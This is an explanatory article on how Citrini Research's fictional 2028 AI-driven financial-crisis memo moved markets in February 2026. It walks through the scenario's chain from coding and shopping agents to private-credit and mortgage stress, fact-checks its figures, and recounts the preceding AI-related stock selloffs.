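# Why a Fictional Scenario from Citrini Research Moved Financial Markets

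## What did Citrini Research publish, and what was it meant to be?

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is a fictional investment memo about artificial intelligence and the US economy. Citrini, a small firm that sells market research through a newsletter, posted it on Sunday 22 February 2026. The memo is about 7,000 words long, is dated 30 June 2028, and looks back on a financial crisis that began because AI worked. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction, in the opening lines. Traders and social media users were sharing it before the weekend ended, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. On Monday, shares in many of the companies it named fell, Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*. Semafor's *Viral AI thought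 experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the worst losses were in the sectors the scenario described, but also mentioned uncertainty over tariffs.

### The firm and the two authors

James van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic, founded Citrini Research in 2023. According to Hidden Forces' page for a podcast interview with him, *Are We About to Enter the First White-Collar Recession?* (2025), he studied biology and psychology at UCLA, left medical school to start an alternative-healthcare business, and began investing his own money in 2018, the year a private equity firm bought the business. Kollmeyer (2025), in *He spotted weight-loss drugs and AI before they became hot*, dates the sale to 2017.

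Van Geelen's reputation in markets dates from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. According to a profile by Oninvest, he announced in late 2022 that he was short the bank's shares, meaning that he would profit if they fell. Garcia, in *This top stock-picker spotted Nvidia and GLP-1s early*, instead reports that he made his money on cheap options that would pay out if interest rates came in lower than traders expected, and that these rose from 2 cents to 93 cents when the bank collapsed. Both accounts may be true. By January 2026, Garcia wrote, Citrini was regularly the top finance newsletter on Substack, with a basic subscription at $999. After the memo appeared, Oninvest reported that it had more than 119,000 subscribers.

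The firm's main product is the "thematic primer", a long article that picks out a trend and lists the shares likely to gain or lose from it. Two primers from 2023 made its reputation. In the one on AI, the firm argued that nobody could yet tell which AI applications would win, but that all of them would need data centres, so the safer bet was on the companies that supply chips, cables, cooling and power. It also expected a later phase in which "agents" would carry out tasks without prompting. The other primer, *Upgrading from Overweight*, covered the new weight-loss drugs. Eleven months later, in *GLP-1 Check In* (2024), the firm reported that shares in the drugmaker Eli Lilly had roughly doubled. It also listed its misses, including its calls on health insurers and on dating apps, which it had expected to benefit from slimmer users.

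According to that review, Citrini's bets on rising prices had done best with the companies that made the drugs, while its bets on falling prices had done best with companies hurt by the knock-on effects of the drugs' success. The 2028 memo takes the same approach to AI, assuming that the technology works and then looking for the losers.

An outsider cannot easily judge how good the overall record is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, repeats van Geelen's claim that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* quotes a figure of "+100%" after costs for the firm's thematic portfolio. The two numbers may cover different portfolios or periods, but both come from van Geelen or his firm. The early calls are easier to check,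 because the firm published them with dates and anyone can look up what the shares did next.

Van Geelen had raised the memo's subject before. In March 2025 Citrini Research ran a piece on whether AI, white-collar job losses and trade policy would together cause a recession, and a few days later he told the Hidden Forces podcast that a "sword of Damocles" hung over the white-collar employee. He also saw a chance to make money from layoffs. Kollmeyer noted in *From on-device AI to the 'girlfriend index,' trading ideas* that the firm's list of trades for 2026 included the view that investors were giving companies too little credit for cutting jobs. One of its picks was the advertising group WPP, which, according to Garcia, could dismiss a fifth of its staff and keep its revenue. Such cuts work for one company, but the memo explores what happens if every company makes them.

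The question came from Alap Shah, according to the memo. After he and Van Geelen worked through the answer together, Van Geelen's firm wrote the memo. Shah wrote two companion essays, the second of which proposes policies for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming* lists him as founder and chief investment officer of LOTUS Technology Management, a fund that bets on some shares rising and others falling, and co-founder of LittleBird, which makes a personal AI assistant. He previously headed Sentieo, a search tool for financial analysts that a competitor bought for a nine-figure sum, and had earlier worked at the investment firms Viking Global and Citadel. eFinancialCareers observed that he could be accused of "talking his book", market slang for publicly arguing for what you stand to profit from, because products like LittleBird have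 taken over in the memo's future. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The label and the disguise

The exact wording of the text framing the memo matters because much of the later dispute was about what Citrini had claimed.

In the preface, Citrini, which had bet on AI for three years, asks whether being right about AI might turn out to be bad for the economy and for shares. It then states, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction," and adds that the piece is neither "bear porn" (gloom for the enjoyment of pessimistic investors) nor "AI doomer fan-fiction". Citrini says its sole intent is to model a possibility that others had left relatively unexplored, and it hopes that readers will come away "more prepared for potential left tail risks". In statistics, the left tail is the thin end of a probability curve that represents the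 worst outcomes, which are improbable but very damaging.

After the preface, Citrini writes as if it were 2028, explaining to its clients in the past tense what went wrong. The date under the title, 22 February 2026, is struck out and replaced with 30 June 2028. The piece is headed "macro memo", a heading Citrini also uses on ordinary posts. It names real companies, some with their stock-market symbols. News headlines in capital letters break up the text, credited to Bloomberg, Reuters or the *Financial Times* and dated 2026, 2027 or 2028. Citrini invented all of these headlines, but did not label them as fictional where they appear. In a screenshot of a single headline, the date would have been the only clue that it was fictional.

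At the end, Citrini leaves the fiction and reminds readers that it is February 2026, share prices are near their record and none of the damage has begun. The firm says it is certain that some of what it has described will not happen, but adds, "We're equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate." It also predicts that the premium on human intelligence, meaning the extra pay that scarce mental skill commands, will narrow, and that some of the assumptions in investors' portfolios will not survive the decade. The disclaimer therefore applies to the sequence of events, but not to the broader trends, which the firm does predict. It does not say how likely it thinks the crisis is.

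Readers took the label in different ways. *A New Kind of AI Worry*, from Chicago's Kent Clark Center, noted that Citrini had been careful to call the memo a scenario and not a forecast. Loeber, in his rebuttal *Contra Citrini7*, called it "AI doomer fiction", a description that the preface rejects. Lichtenberg's article from the Monday shifts from one reading to the other, introducing the memo as a "thought exercise" and then saying that Citrini "forecasts" layoffs and "predicted" the end of travel booking sites. A day later, in *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026), Lichtenberg warned that the story risked "mutating into fact" as investors passed it from phone to phone. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of Americans although the broadcasters had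 occasionally told listeners that it was drama.

### Scenario, forecast and share price

A forecaster claims that something will happen, or that it has a certain chance of happening, and we can check that claim against events. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A scenario writer claims that if one thing happened, another would probably follow. Readers can test a scenario by asking whether its starting point is possible, whether each step follows from the last, and whether it shows them something they had overlooked. Bank regulators use scenarios to test whether a lender would survive a hypothetical recession.

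Each added detail makes a story more vivid but can't make it more likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Such a low probability would be a serious weakness if Citrini's memo were a forecast, but it is normal for a scenario. A critic like Loeber, who grants the memo "some small probability of occurring", is therefore not contradicting anything in its preface.

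Why should investors care about a future that they think unlikely? Because of what a share price is. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and nobody knows what those will be, so its price is roughly the value today of the profits that investors expect, weighted by probability:

price ≈ (p₁ × V₁) + (p₂ × V₂) + …

Each V stands for what the share would be worth today if one particular future were certain, and each p for the probability that investors give to that future. The probabilities add up to one. "Worth today" is there because distant money counts for less: at a yearly return of 8%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now. (Investors who dislike risk will pay somewhat less than the formula gives.)

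Suppose shares in a delivery company are worth $100 if its business carries on and $20 if AI takes its customers away. With a 5% chance of losing them, the price should be 0.95 × $100 plus 0.05 × $20, which is $96. If that chance rises to 15%, the price drops to $88, a fall of about 8%, even though investors still think the company will probably be fine. The odds matter more here than how far the shares would fall if AI took the customers. If investors keep the chance at 5% but decide the shares would then be worth nothing, the price is $95, only a dollar lower than before. An investor can therefore sell shares because of the memo while still thinking its scenario improbable. This arithmetic doesn't show whether a piece of fiction is a good enough reason to change the odds.

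### The businesses in the memo

The memo's bad future starts with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would compare flights and hotels, keep to the budget and make the bookings. Agents that write software were already on sale in February 2026, and the scenario builds on two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

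Software as a service, or SaaS, is software that customers rent by subscription, often at a price per user, or "seat". If a client paying for 1,000 seats dismisses 15% of its staff, it needs only 850, and the software company loses 15% of that client's payments even though nobody has built a better product. Citrini uses the example of ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for organising office work.

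An intermediary is a company that earns money by handling transactions between buyers and sellers, as DoorDash does for diners and restaurants. When a shopper pays $100 by credit card, the shop gives up $2 or $3, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. Many intermediaries do useful work, but Citrini argues that they also profit from customers' habit and impatience, because people open the app they know and seldom compare five others. A software agent would have no reason not to compare them all.

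Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly to companies, instead of bank loans or publicly traded bonds. Because these loans seldom change hands, they have no daily market price to show that a borrower is in trouble, and the fund's managers estimate their value themselves. Citrini's example is Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software. Two private equity firms bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, and a group of lenders led by the investment firm Blackstone lent $5 billion. The purchase is real, but Citrini made up the default it reports for September 2027 and attributed the headline to the *Financial Times*.

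## How does the scenario get from better AI to a financial crisis?

The invented Zendesk default is one event in a longer chain. Citrini Research opens the memo at the end of that chain, on 30 June 2028. The latest US unemployment figure is 10.2%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Workers' share of GDP (the value of everything the country produces) has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. The rest of the memo explains how the damage spread from software companies to shopping, household spending, corporate loans and finally mortgages.

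In the scenario, companies begin replacing staff with AI in early 2026. At first, profits rise, and the S&P 500 nears 8,000 by October.

### Software companies lose their hold on prices

The scenario starts with coding agents, which improve sharply in late 2025. A competent developer using one can copy the main functions of a mid-sized software product in weeks. The copy has gaps, but it is good enough for a manager facing a $500,000 annual renewal to consider building a replacement. Just raising that possibility can win the client a discount. In the memo's example, a salesperson expects the usual 5% price increase, but the client's buyer mentions that he has been talking to OpenAI about replacing the product, and they settle on a 30% discount. Smaller suppliers such as Monday.com, Zapier and Asana do worse. New competitors, who can also write software cheaply now, push prices down further.

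ServiceNow then loses seats as its clients lay people off. In October 2026 it reports that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23% to 14%, and it dismisses 15% of its workforce. Its shares fall 18%. It spends the savings from the layoffs on AI, the technology that is hurting its business. Citrini contrasts this with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted a new technology and slowly failed. The threatened companies of 2026 don't have the option of resisting, so they become the most eager buyers of AI, using the savings from each round of job cuts to buy tools that make further cuts possible.

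The leap in coding agents was real. Nine days before the memo, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. The negotiation is fictional, since it is set in the summer of 2026, after the memo, and ServiceNow's results are fictional too.

ServiceNow's real pricing also makes it less vulnerable than the memo implies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Investors continue to punish ServiceNow despite strong earnings* that the company sells some services by the seat and others, particularly its newer AI products, by usage, so a client with 15% fewer staff would not automatically pay 15% less. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, told Kahn that replacing established software suppliers with home-made AI tools was "a parlor trick" that few customers were falling for, though he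 has an obvious interest in that view. Even if he is right, the memo's argument depends on customers being able to make a believable threat to leave when their contracts come up for renewal, not on many of them leaving.

### Shopping agents go after the fees

By early 2027 the agents have reached consumers. Qwen, a Chinese family of AI models, gains an open-source shopping agent, and within weeks every major AI assistant has a similar one. These agents run in the background without waiting for instructions. They cancel forgotten subscriptions, challenge prices that jump after a trial period, and compare every seller before each purchase.

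Travel booking sites lose business early because an AI agent can put together flights, hotels and refunds faster and more cheaply than they can. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums they had earned from customers who renewed without shopping around. Estate agents had charged high commissions partly because they knew the market better than buyers did, but an AI agent with decades of sales records gives buyers the same knowledge. The buyer's side commission falls from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%, which on a $500,000 house means from at least $12,500 to less than $5,000.

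In the scenario, AI agents threaten DoorDash in two ways. Coding agents let developers launch rival delivery apps in weeks, and these rivals attract drivers by giving them 90–95% of the delivery fee. Shopping agents then check DoorDash and twenty of these unknown apps and pick the cheapest.

The agents then look for ways to avoid the 2–3% fee on card purchases. Most do so by using stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. In April 2027 Mastercard reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%. Its revenue is still growing by 6%, but its shares fall 9% the next day. Visa's shares also fall, then recover some of the loss because analysts think Visa is better placed to handle stablecoins. The banks that issue the cards have more to lose, because they collect most of the fee. American Express does worst, because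 its customers are losing their office jobs while agents are bypassing its fees.

Citrini adds that Synchrony, Capital One and Discover each fall by more than 10%, and gives a ticker symbol for each. But Discover no longer had its own shares, because Capital One had completed its takeover on 18 May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Capital One Finishes Discover Acquisition After 15-Month Journey* (2025) reported. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that nobody checked the list of companies very closely.

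In February 2026, this link had the least evidence of any in the scenario. The fees, commissions and customer inertia existed, but the mass switch to shopping agents had not happened, and the memo supports it only with figures from its own fictional future. For example, it says that by March 2027 the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

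### Professionals lose their incomes

Citrini illustrates the next part with a friend, a senior product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 in 2025. She loses her job in the company's third round of layoffs, searches for six months, and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Several hundred thousand others make similar moves, and the competition pushes down pay for people already doing such work. Self-driving vehicles then begin to threaten the driving jobs as well. Meanwhile, professionals still employed save more in case they are next.

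The damage takes time to show because high earners use their savings to keep up appearances for two or three quarters. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, but investors become alarmed in the third, when new claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000, the most since April 2020.

Citrini argues that layoffs among well-paid people would do more harm than other layoffs because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, and the top 20% for about 65%. If a tenth of households do half the spending, they spend on average nine times as much per household as the other 90%. Companies that sell cars, holidays and restaurant meals would therefore lose far more sales from each of these layoffs than from others.

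But nobody knows the true share. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) put it at 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, citing Mark Zandi, chief economist of the research firm Moody's Analytics. The memo rounds up this figure, which was probably the best-known estimate when it came out. Moody's later changed its method to allow for taxes and got 45.8% for 2025, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The government's household survey gives only 22.9% for 2024. If that figure is right, a household in the top tenth spends less than three times as much as one in the rest, and this step in the scenario is much weaker.

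Both methods have faults. Moody's infers spending instead of observing it. Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* that the firm uses data on wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. The government asks people directly, but they forget some of what they buy, and the richest are the least willing to answer. Horwich concludes that the Moody's figure is probably too high and the survey figure too low. Horwich gives the Moody's estimate for the top 20% as 59%, which is also below the memo's number.

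In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment also cuts discretionary spending, meaning spending on things people could do without, by "something like" 3–4%. The memo doesn't show the calculation, but elsewhere it attributes about 75% of such spending to white-collar workers. If 2% of them, with average habits, stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. Much of the projected fall must therefore come from layoffs hitting the best-paid or from people who still have jobs cutting back out of fear. Both happen in the memo, so the figure is possible.

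### The displacement spiral and ghost GDP

The scenario describes a loop that Citrini calls the "human intelligence displacement spiral". AI improves, so companies need fewer workers. Laid-off workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue. Those companies buy more AI to cut costs, and AI improves again.

The memo describes this as "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", where "negative" means harmful. An engineer would call it positive feedback, because each round of layoffs leads to another. In negative feedback, a change sets off a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

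An ordinary recession tends to correct itself. When builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall, and building starts again. In Citrini's scenario, companies keep buying AI even as their sales fall, because they pay for it by cutting their wage bill. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Half of the $30 million cut from the wage bill goes to AI suppliers, and the company keeps the other half. This is how the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC can keep prospering in the memo while the consumer economy shrinks.

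Citrini uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". In its example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to produce. The output still counts toward GDP, but the workers no longer have that pay to spend on rent, lunches and holidays. The income goes to the chips' owners instead, and Citrini assumes that their spending won't make up the difference. Economists later disputed this assumption.

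The memo is not quite consistent about output. Real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row by mid-2027, but in the passage on taxes, set in 2028, "the output is still there" and just no longer flows through households. Output per worker can rise while GDP falls if enough people are out of work, but then some of the drop in spending reflects lower output.

Labour's share of GDP is the statistic closest to the idea, and it was falling. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the share had dropped to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. It had been 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, so it fell about ten points in twenty-five years. In the memo, it falls ten points in four years, so the scenario takes a real trend and makes it about six times as fast.

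### Software loans default, and the losses reach life insurers

Up to this point in the scenario, the damage is to jobs, sales and share prices. It becomes a financial crisis through private credit, which had paid for many purchases of software companies. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) confirms that private lenders helped finance the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets. These lenders have little physical property to seize if a borrower fails, so they depend heavily on the borrower's customers continuing to pay.

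Zendesk's lenders based its loan on annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly income from subscriptions. In the memo, AI agents solve customers' problems without Zendesk's software, so the subscriptions dry up and the company breaks the terms of its loan. The lenders then value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar.

The real loan was as unusual as the memo suggests. Latham & Watkins represented the lenders, and its *Latham Advises on Financings in Zendesk's US$10.2 Billion Acquisition* (2022) calls the loan the largest ARR financing ever. But the $5 billion figure was roughly the most that Zendesk could borrow, not what it owed on the first day. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Led Group Provides $5 Billion of Debt for Zendesk* (2022) broke it down into a $3.75 billion loan, a $350 million credit line, and $750 million to $1 billion that the company could draw later.

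The memo also leaves out that Zendesk could change what it charges for. Tutova (2026) reports in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* that in August 2024, eighteen months before the memo, the company began charging for each problem resolved automatically. Under such pricing, automation brings in revenue as well as destroying it. Still, this type of loan can fail. The investment firm Thoma Bravo bought the software company Medallia in 2021 with about $2 billion of ARR debt, but later gave it up and lost its own investment of roughly $5 billion, according to With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders*.

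The Zendesk loan is too small to cause a crisis by itself. At 58 cents on the dollar, its lenders have lost at most $2.1 billion, in a private credit market that the memo puts at more than $2.5 trillion. Citrini concedes that this "should have been survivable". Investors in these funds commit their money for seven to ten years, so they can't all demand it back at once as a bank's depositors can. In the memo, executives at Blackstone, KKR and Apollo put their exposure to software at 7–13% of assets. The figures the firms actually reported in February 2026 were lower, at about 2% for Apollo and about 7% for Blackstone and KKR, according to S&P Global's *Private equity's volume of software deals slowed as AI risks grew* (2026).

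In the memo, life insurance turns survivable losses into a crash. Apollo owns the insurer Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield owns American Equity. These insurers sell annuities, which turn a customer's savings into a retirement income, and they invest the money in private loans that their parent companies arrange. The parent earns a return on the insurance business and a fee for managing the investments. So the long-term money behind private credit is partly the retirement savings of ordinary households, which insurance regulators have to protect.

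In the memo, when the loans start to fail, regulators demand that insurers hold more capital against them. The insurers then have to raise money or sell assets at a time when few investors want to provide money or buy assets. The rating agency Moody's warns that it may downgrade Athene, and Apollo's shares lose 22% in two days. Many of the insurers have also passed risks to sister companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can work out who will bear the losses. Share prices crash in November 2027.

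The ownership and the close ties are real. About a fifth of the investments of Athene's US group and of Global Atlantic come from loans to affiliated funds, according to the rating agency AM Best, cited by the Washington think tank CEPR. National Mortgage News' *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* reports that state and federal regulators are examining life insurers' private credit, and that many offshore affiliates don't have to publish their finances. That makes the confusion over losses that the memo describes quite plausible. The wave of defaults, the new capital rules and the warning on Athene are fictional.

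### Mortgages come into doubt while politicians argue

The last step involves a much larger sum, US home loans, which the memo puts at $13 trillion. ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed: Household debt reached nearly $19T in Q4* (2026) gives $13.17 trillion for the end of 2025. A lender who grants a thirty-year mortgage assumes that the borrower will keep earning roughly the same income. In the years before 2008, many lenders made loans that borrowers could never afford. The borrowers in the memo, by contrast, have excellent credit records and paid 20% of the price up front. Their loans were sound until their professions lost value.

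For a while, these households keep paying their mortgages by draining their savings and cutting other spending, which weakens the economy further. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and potential buyers are worried about their own jobs. Missed payments remain well below 2008 levels, and the memo ends before any full mortgage crisis. Citrini writes that if one comes, the S&P 500 could fall 57% from its peak, to about 3,500. In reality, missed payments at the end of 2025 were still near their long-term lows but had been rising steadily, according to *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?*, a discussion paper from the New York Fed.

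In the memo, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates and buy bad debt, but this doesn't help much, because cheap borrowing gives no company a reason to rehire someone whose work an AI agent does for $200 a month. The government gets most of its revenue from taxes on pay, so its receipts run 12% below official projections just as more people need support.

In the scenario, Congress is considering two bills. The "Transition Economy Act" would send money directly to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing used to run AI systems. The "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure, something between a national investment fund and a royalty, and distribute the dividends to households. The right calls the transfers Marxism and warns that taxing computing would hand the lead to China, while the left suspects that the big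 AI companies would write the tax to suit themselves. Neither bill has passed when the memo ends, and protesters have spent three weeks blockading the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. These bills are separate from co-author Alap Shah's real proposal, which Hidden Forces calls the "American Prosperity Compact".

### The companies in the memo

| Part in the story | Companies |
|---|---|
| Software suppliers that lose pricing power or customers | ServiceNow, Monday.com, Zapier, Asana, Zendesk |
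| Employer that lays off the product manager | Salesforce |
| Delivery and ride apps | DoorDash, Uber |
| Card networks and card issuers | Mastercard, Visa, American Express, Synchrony, Capital One, Discover |
| Investment firms that lend or own insurers | Blackstone, Apollo, KKR, Brookfield, Blue Owl, HPS |
| Insurers owned by those firms | Athene, Global Atlantic, American Equity |
| Zendesk's owners | Hellman & Friedman, Permira |
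| Indian IT services firms that lose contracts | TCS, Infosys, Wipro |
| Suppliers of AI, chips and power | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, TSMC, GE Vernova |

The Indian firms appear in a side story in which coding agents undercut their cheaper programmers and the rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months. A few other companies, including Moody's, Zillow and Indeed, appear only as sources of data or ratings. The memo names no travel site, estate agency or home insurer, although it predicts trouble for all three kinds of business. Some companies on the list, including Zendesk and Zapier, were privately owned, so investors could not have sold their shares in response.

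## What did investors already fear about AI in February 2026?

Investors had been selling shares in some of the companies in the memo for weeks before Citrini Research published it. In the scenario, ServiceNow's shares fall 18% in October 2026. The real shares had already lost more than a fifth of their value over three days: 29 January, 3 February and 5 February. Shares in Salesforce, Blue Owl and the Indian IT firms had also fallen because of worries about AI.

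By mid-February, people on Wall Street were calling a pattern of AI-related sell-offs the "AI scare trade". It usually began when an AI company announced a product. Investors then sold shares in established companies that did similar work, often before anyone knew how good the product was.

### Six weeks of selling

Software stocks fell early in the year, after Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January. Cowork is an office version of the company's coding agent and can turn screenshots into spreadsheets or write reports from notes. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* reported that Intuit, which owns the tax program TurboTax, then had its worst week in four years.

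On 29 January, shares in the German software company SAP plunged after its revenue forecast disappointed analysts. *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over* (Chauhan, 2026) reported that ServiceNow's shares also fell, even though its forecast for subscription revenue was better than analysts expected. By then, a fund tracking US software shares was about 22% below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*.

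Also on 29 January, Google released Project Genie, which creates interactive worlds from text or pictures. Shares in video-game companies dropped the next day, according to *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026). On 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Cowork automate legal, sales, marketing and data work. The main reaction came on Tuesday 3 February, according to *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (Reuters, 2026). Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw as well as the news agency, had their worst day on record that day.

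Singh and Ahmed of Reuters calculated that the software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost about $1 trillion in market value between 28 January and 5 February. Investors were also selling shares in the investment firms that had lent to software companies, which is the private credit link in the memo.

The following week, the selling spread to one industry after another. Insurance brokers fell on Monday 9 February, and *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) linked the fall to an app from the shopping site Insurify that compares car insurance inside ChatGPT. The app doesn't fully explain the fall, because it had been available since 3 February and the brokers that fell most mainly serve businesses, not drivers. But investors were not abandoning shares in general, since the S&P 500 rose 0.5% that day (Divine, *Stock Shock*).

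Wealth managers' stocks fell next. The Daily Upside's *Why Altruist's New AI Tax Tool Spooked Investors* explained that Altruist, which holds clients' investments for independent financial advisers, had launched a tool that devises tax strategies from a client's documents. The stocks of three large competitors had their worst day since the previous April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026).

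Freight companies' shares fell on 12 February because of an announcement by Algorhythm Holdings, which had sold karaoke machines until it turned to logistics in 2024. Algorhythm said its SemiCab platform helped customers handle 300–400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. The company had a stock-market value of $6 million and quarterly sales of less than $2 million, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'*. Ajesh Kapoor, who founded and runs SemiCab, told Dezember and Berger (2026), in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*, that SemiCab was handling thousands of loads a month in India. CH Robinson, whose shares were among those that fell most, manages more than 100,000 shipments a day.

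Shares in the property firm CBRE fell even though no new AI product had prompted the drop. Its chief executive, Bob Sulentic, had said that companies would need less office space if AI left fewer people in offices, but only over the long term. Investors worried that CBRE's customers would employ fewer people, as ServiceNow's customers do in the memo.

*Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.57% on the day freight shares fell, and that Asian markets dropped the next morning. The word "global" in the headline was an exaggeration, since British and European shares were flat or slightly up in early trading. Gold and bitcoin had also fallen, so fear of AI was probably only part of the reason for the selloff.

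| Date in 2026 | Event | Size of the falls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week or so after 12 January | Anthropic releases Claude Cowork | Intuit 16%; Adobe and Salesforce more than 11% each | The Decoder |
| 29 January | SAP and ServiceNow give forecasts | SAP more than 16%; ServiceNow 11% | Chauhan |
| 30 January | Investors react to Google's Project Genie | Unity 21%; Roblox 12%; Take-Two 10% (afternoon prices) | Kachwala |
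| 3 February | Investors react to Anthropic's plug-ins | LegalZoom 19.7%; Thomson Reuters nearly 18%; RELX 14% | Reuters |
| 9 February | Investors react to Insurify's app | Willis Towers Watson 12%; Gallagher 9.9%; Aon 9.3% | Hughes |
| 10 February | Altruist launches its tax tool | Schwab, Raymond James and LPL more than 7% each | ThinkAdvisor |
| 12 February | CBRE's chief executive discusses office demand | CBRE 8.8% | Edwards |
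| 12 February | Algorhythm promotes SemiCab | Landstar 16%; CH Robinson 15%; Kuehne + Nagel 13% | SupplyChainBrain |
| 13 February | Asian markets follow Wall Street down | India's Nifty 50 1.5%; China's CSI 300 1.3%; Japan's Nikkei 1.2% | Edwards |

Anthropic announced a security tool on 20 February, two days before the memo.

### From one fear to its opposite

For much of 2025, investors asked whether AI was a bubble. Technology companies were spending enormous sums on data centres, and nobody knew if customers would ever pay enough to cover the cost. By February 2026, many were asking whether AI agents would make whole companies unnecessary. The newsletter Opening Bell Daily described the change as a swing from "historic bubble" to "existential anti-bubble".

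Investors also still feared that spending on AI would not pay off. On 29 January, while software shares were falling because investors worried AI might work too well, Microsoft's shares lost 10% after it reported record AI spending and slower cloud growth. Semafor's *Tech stocks fall on AI spending jitters* (2026) quoted an analyst who said investors were again worrying that AI might not be "as immediately lucrative as hoped". Both fears could come true, because AI could take customers from software companies while competition kept its price too low to repay the cost of the data centres. Microsoft would suffer either way, since it builds data centres and also rents out software by the user.

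### Why software, payments and services looked exposed

Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters that AI tools threatened per-seat pricing by letting businesses "do more with fewer staff".

Investors also feared that clients might leave their software suppliers, because coding agents had made software much cheaper to copy. Two executives at Palantir, a data-analysis company, argued on an earnings call that AI had become good enough at writing and managing business software to make many SaaS companies irrelevant. Fortune (2026) linked their argument to a $300 billion fall in the value of technology shares in one session. Palantir sells AI software itself, so its executives had reason to talk down older suppliers.

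In services, investors feared for companies that charged for finding information, comparing options or arranging deals, such as legal databases, insurance brokers and freight brokers. Payments companies could be vulnerable for a similar reason, since AI agents might settle bills without them. Opening Bell Daily set out this reasoning on 24 February, after the memo had already brought it to investors' attention. SupplyChainBrain's list of industries hit by fear of AI up to 12 February included software, property, private credit, insurance brokers and wealth managers, but not card networks or delivery apps. Citrini therefore repeated several fears that investors were already acting on and extended them to payments and delivery.

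Good results could not dispel investors' fears about these companies. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, told Singh and Ahmed that near-term earnings would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". Thomson Reuters raised its dividend on 5 February and reported results largely in line with forecasts, yet its shares fell another 5.6%.

A simple example shows why the long term matters so much. Suppose a software company will earn $1 a share next year, investors expect that profit to grow by 6% a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 8% a year. The standard formula for a steadily growing profit gives:

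price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate) = $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.06) = $50

About $41 of that $50 comes from profits more than ten years away. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out all of the company's profits after the tenth year. They should take 20% off the $41, or about $8. The price then drops 17%, to about $42, even though nobody has changed a forecast for the next ten years.

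A company that earns $4 a share and never grows is also worth $50 at the same required return, but only about $23 of that comes from profits after the tenth year. The same doubt therefore lowers its price by about $4.60, or 9%.

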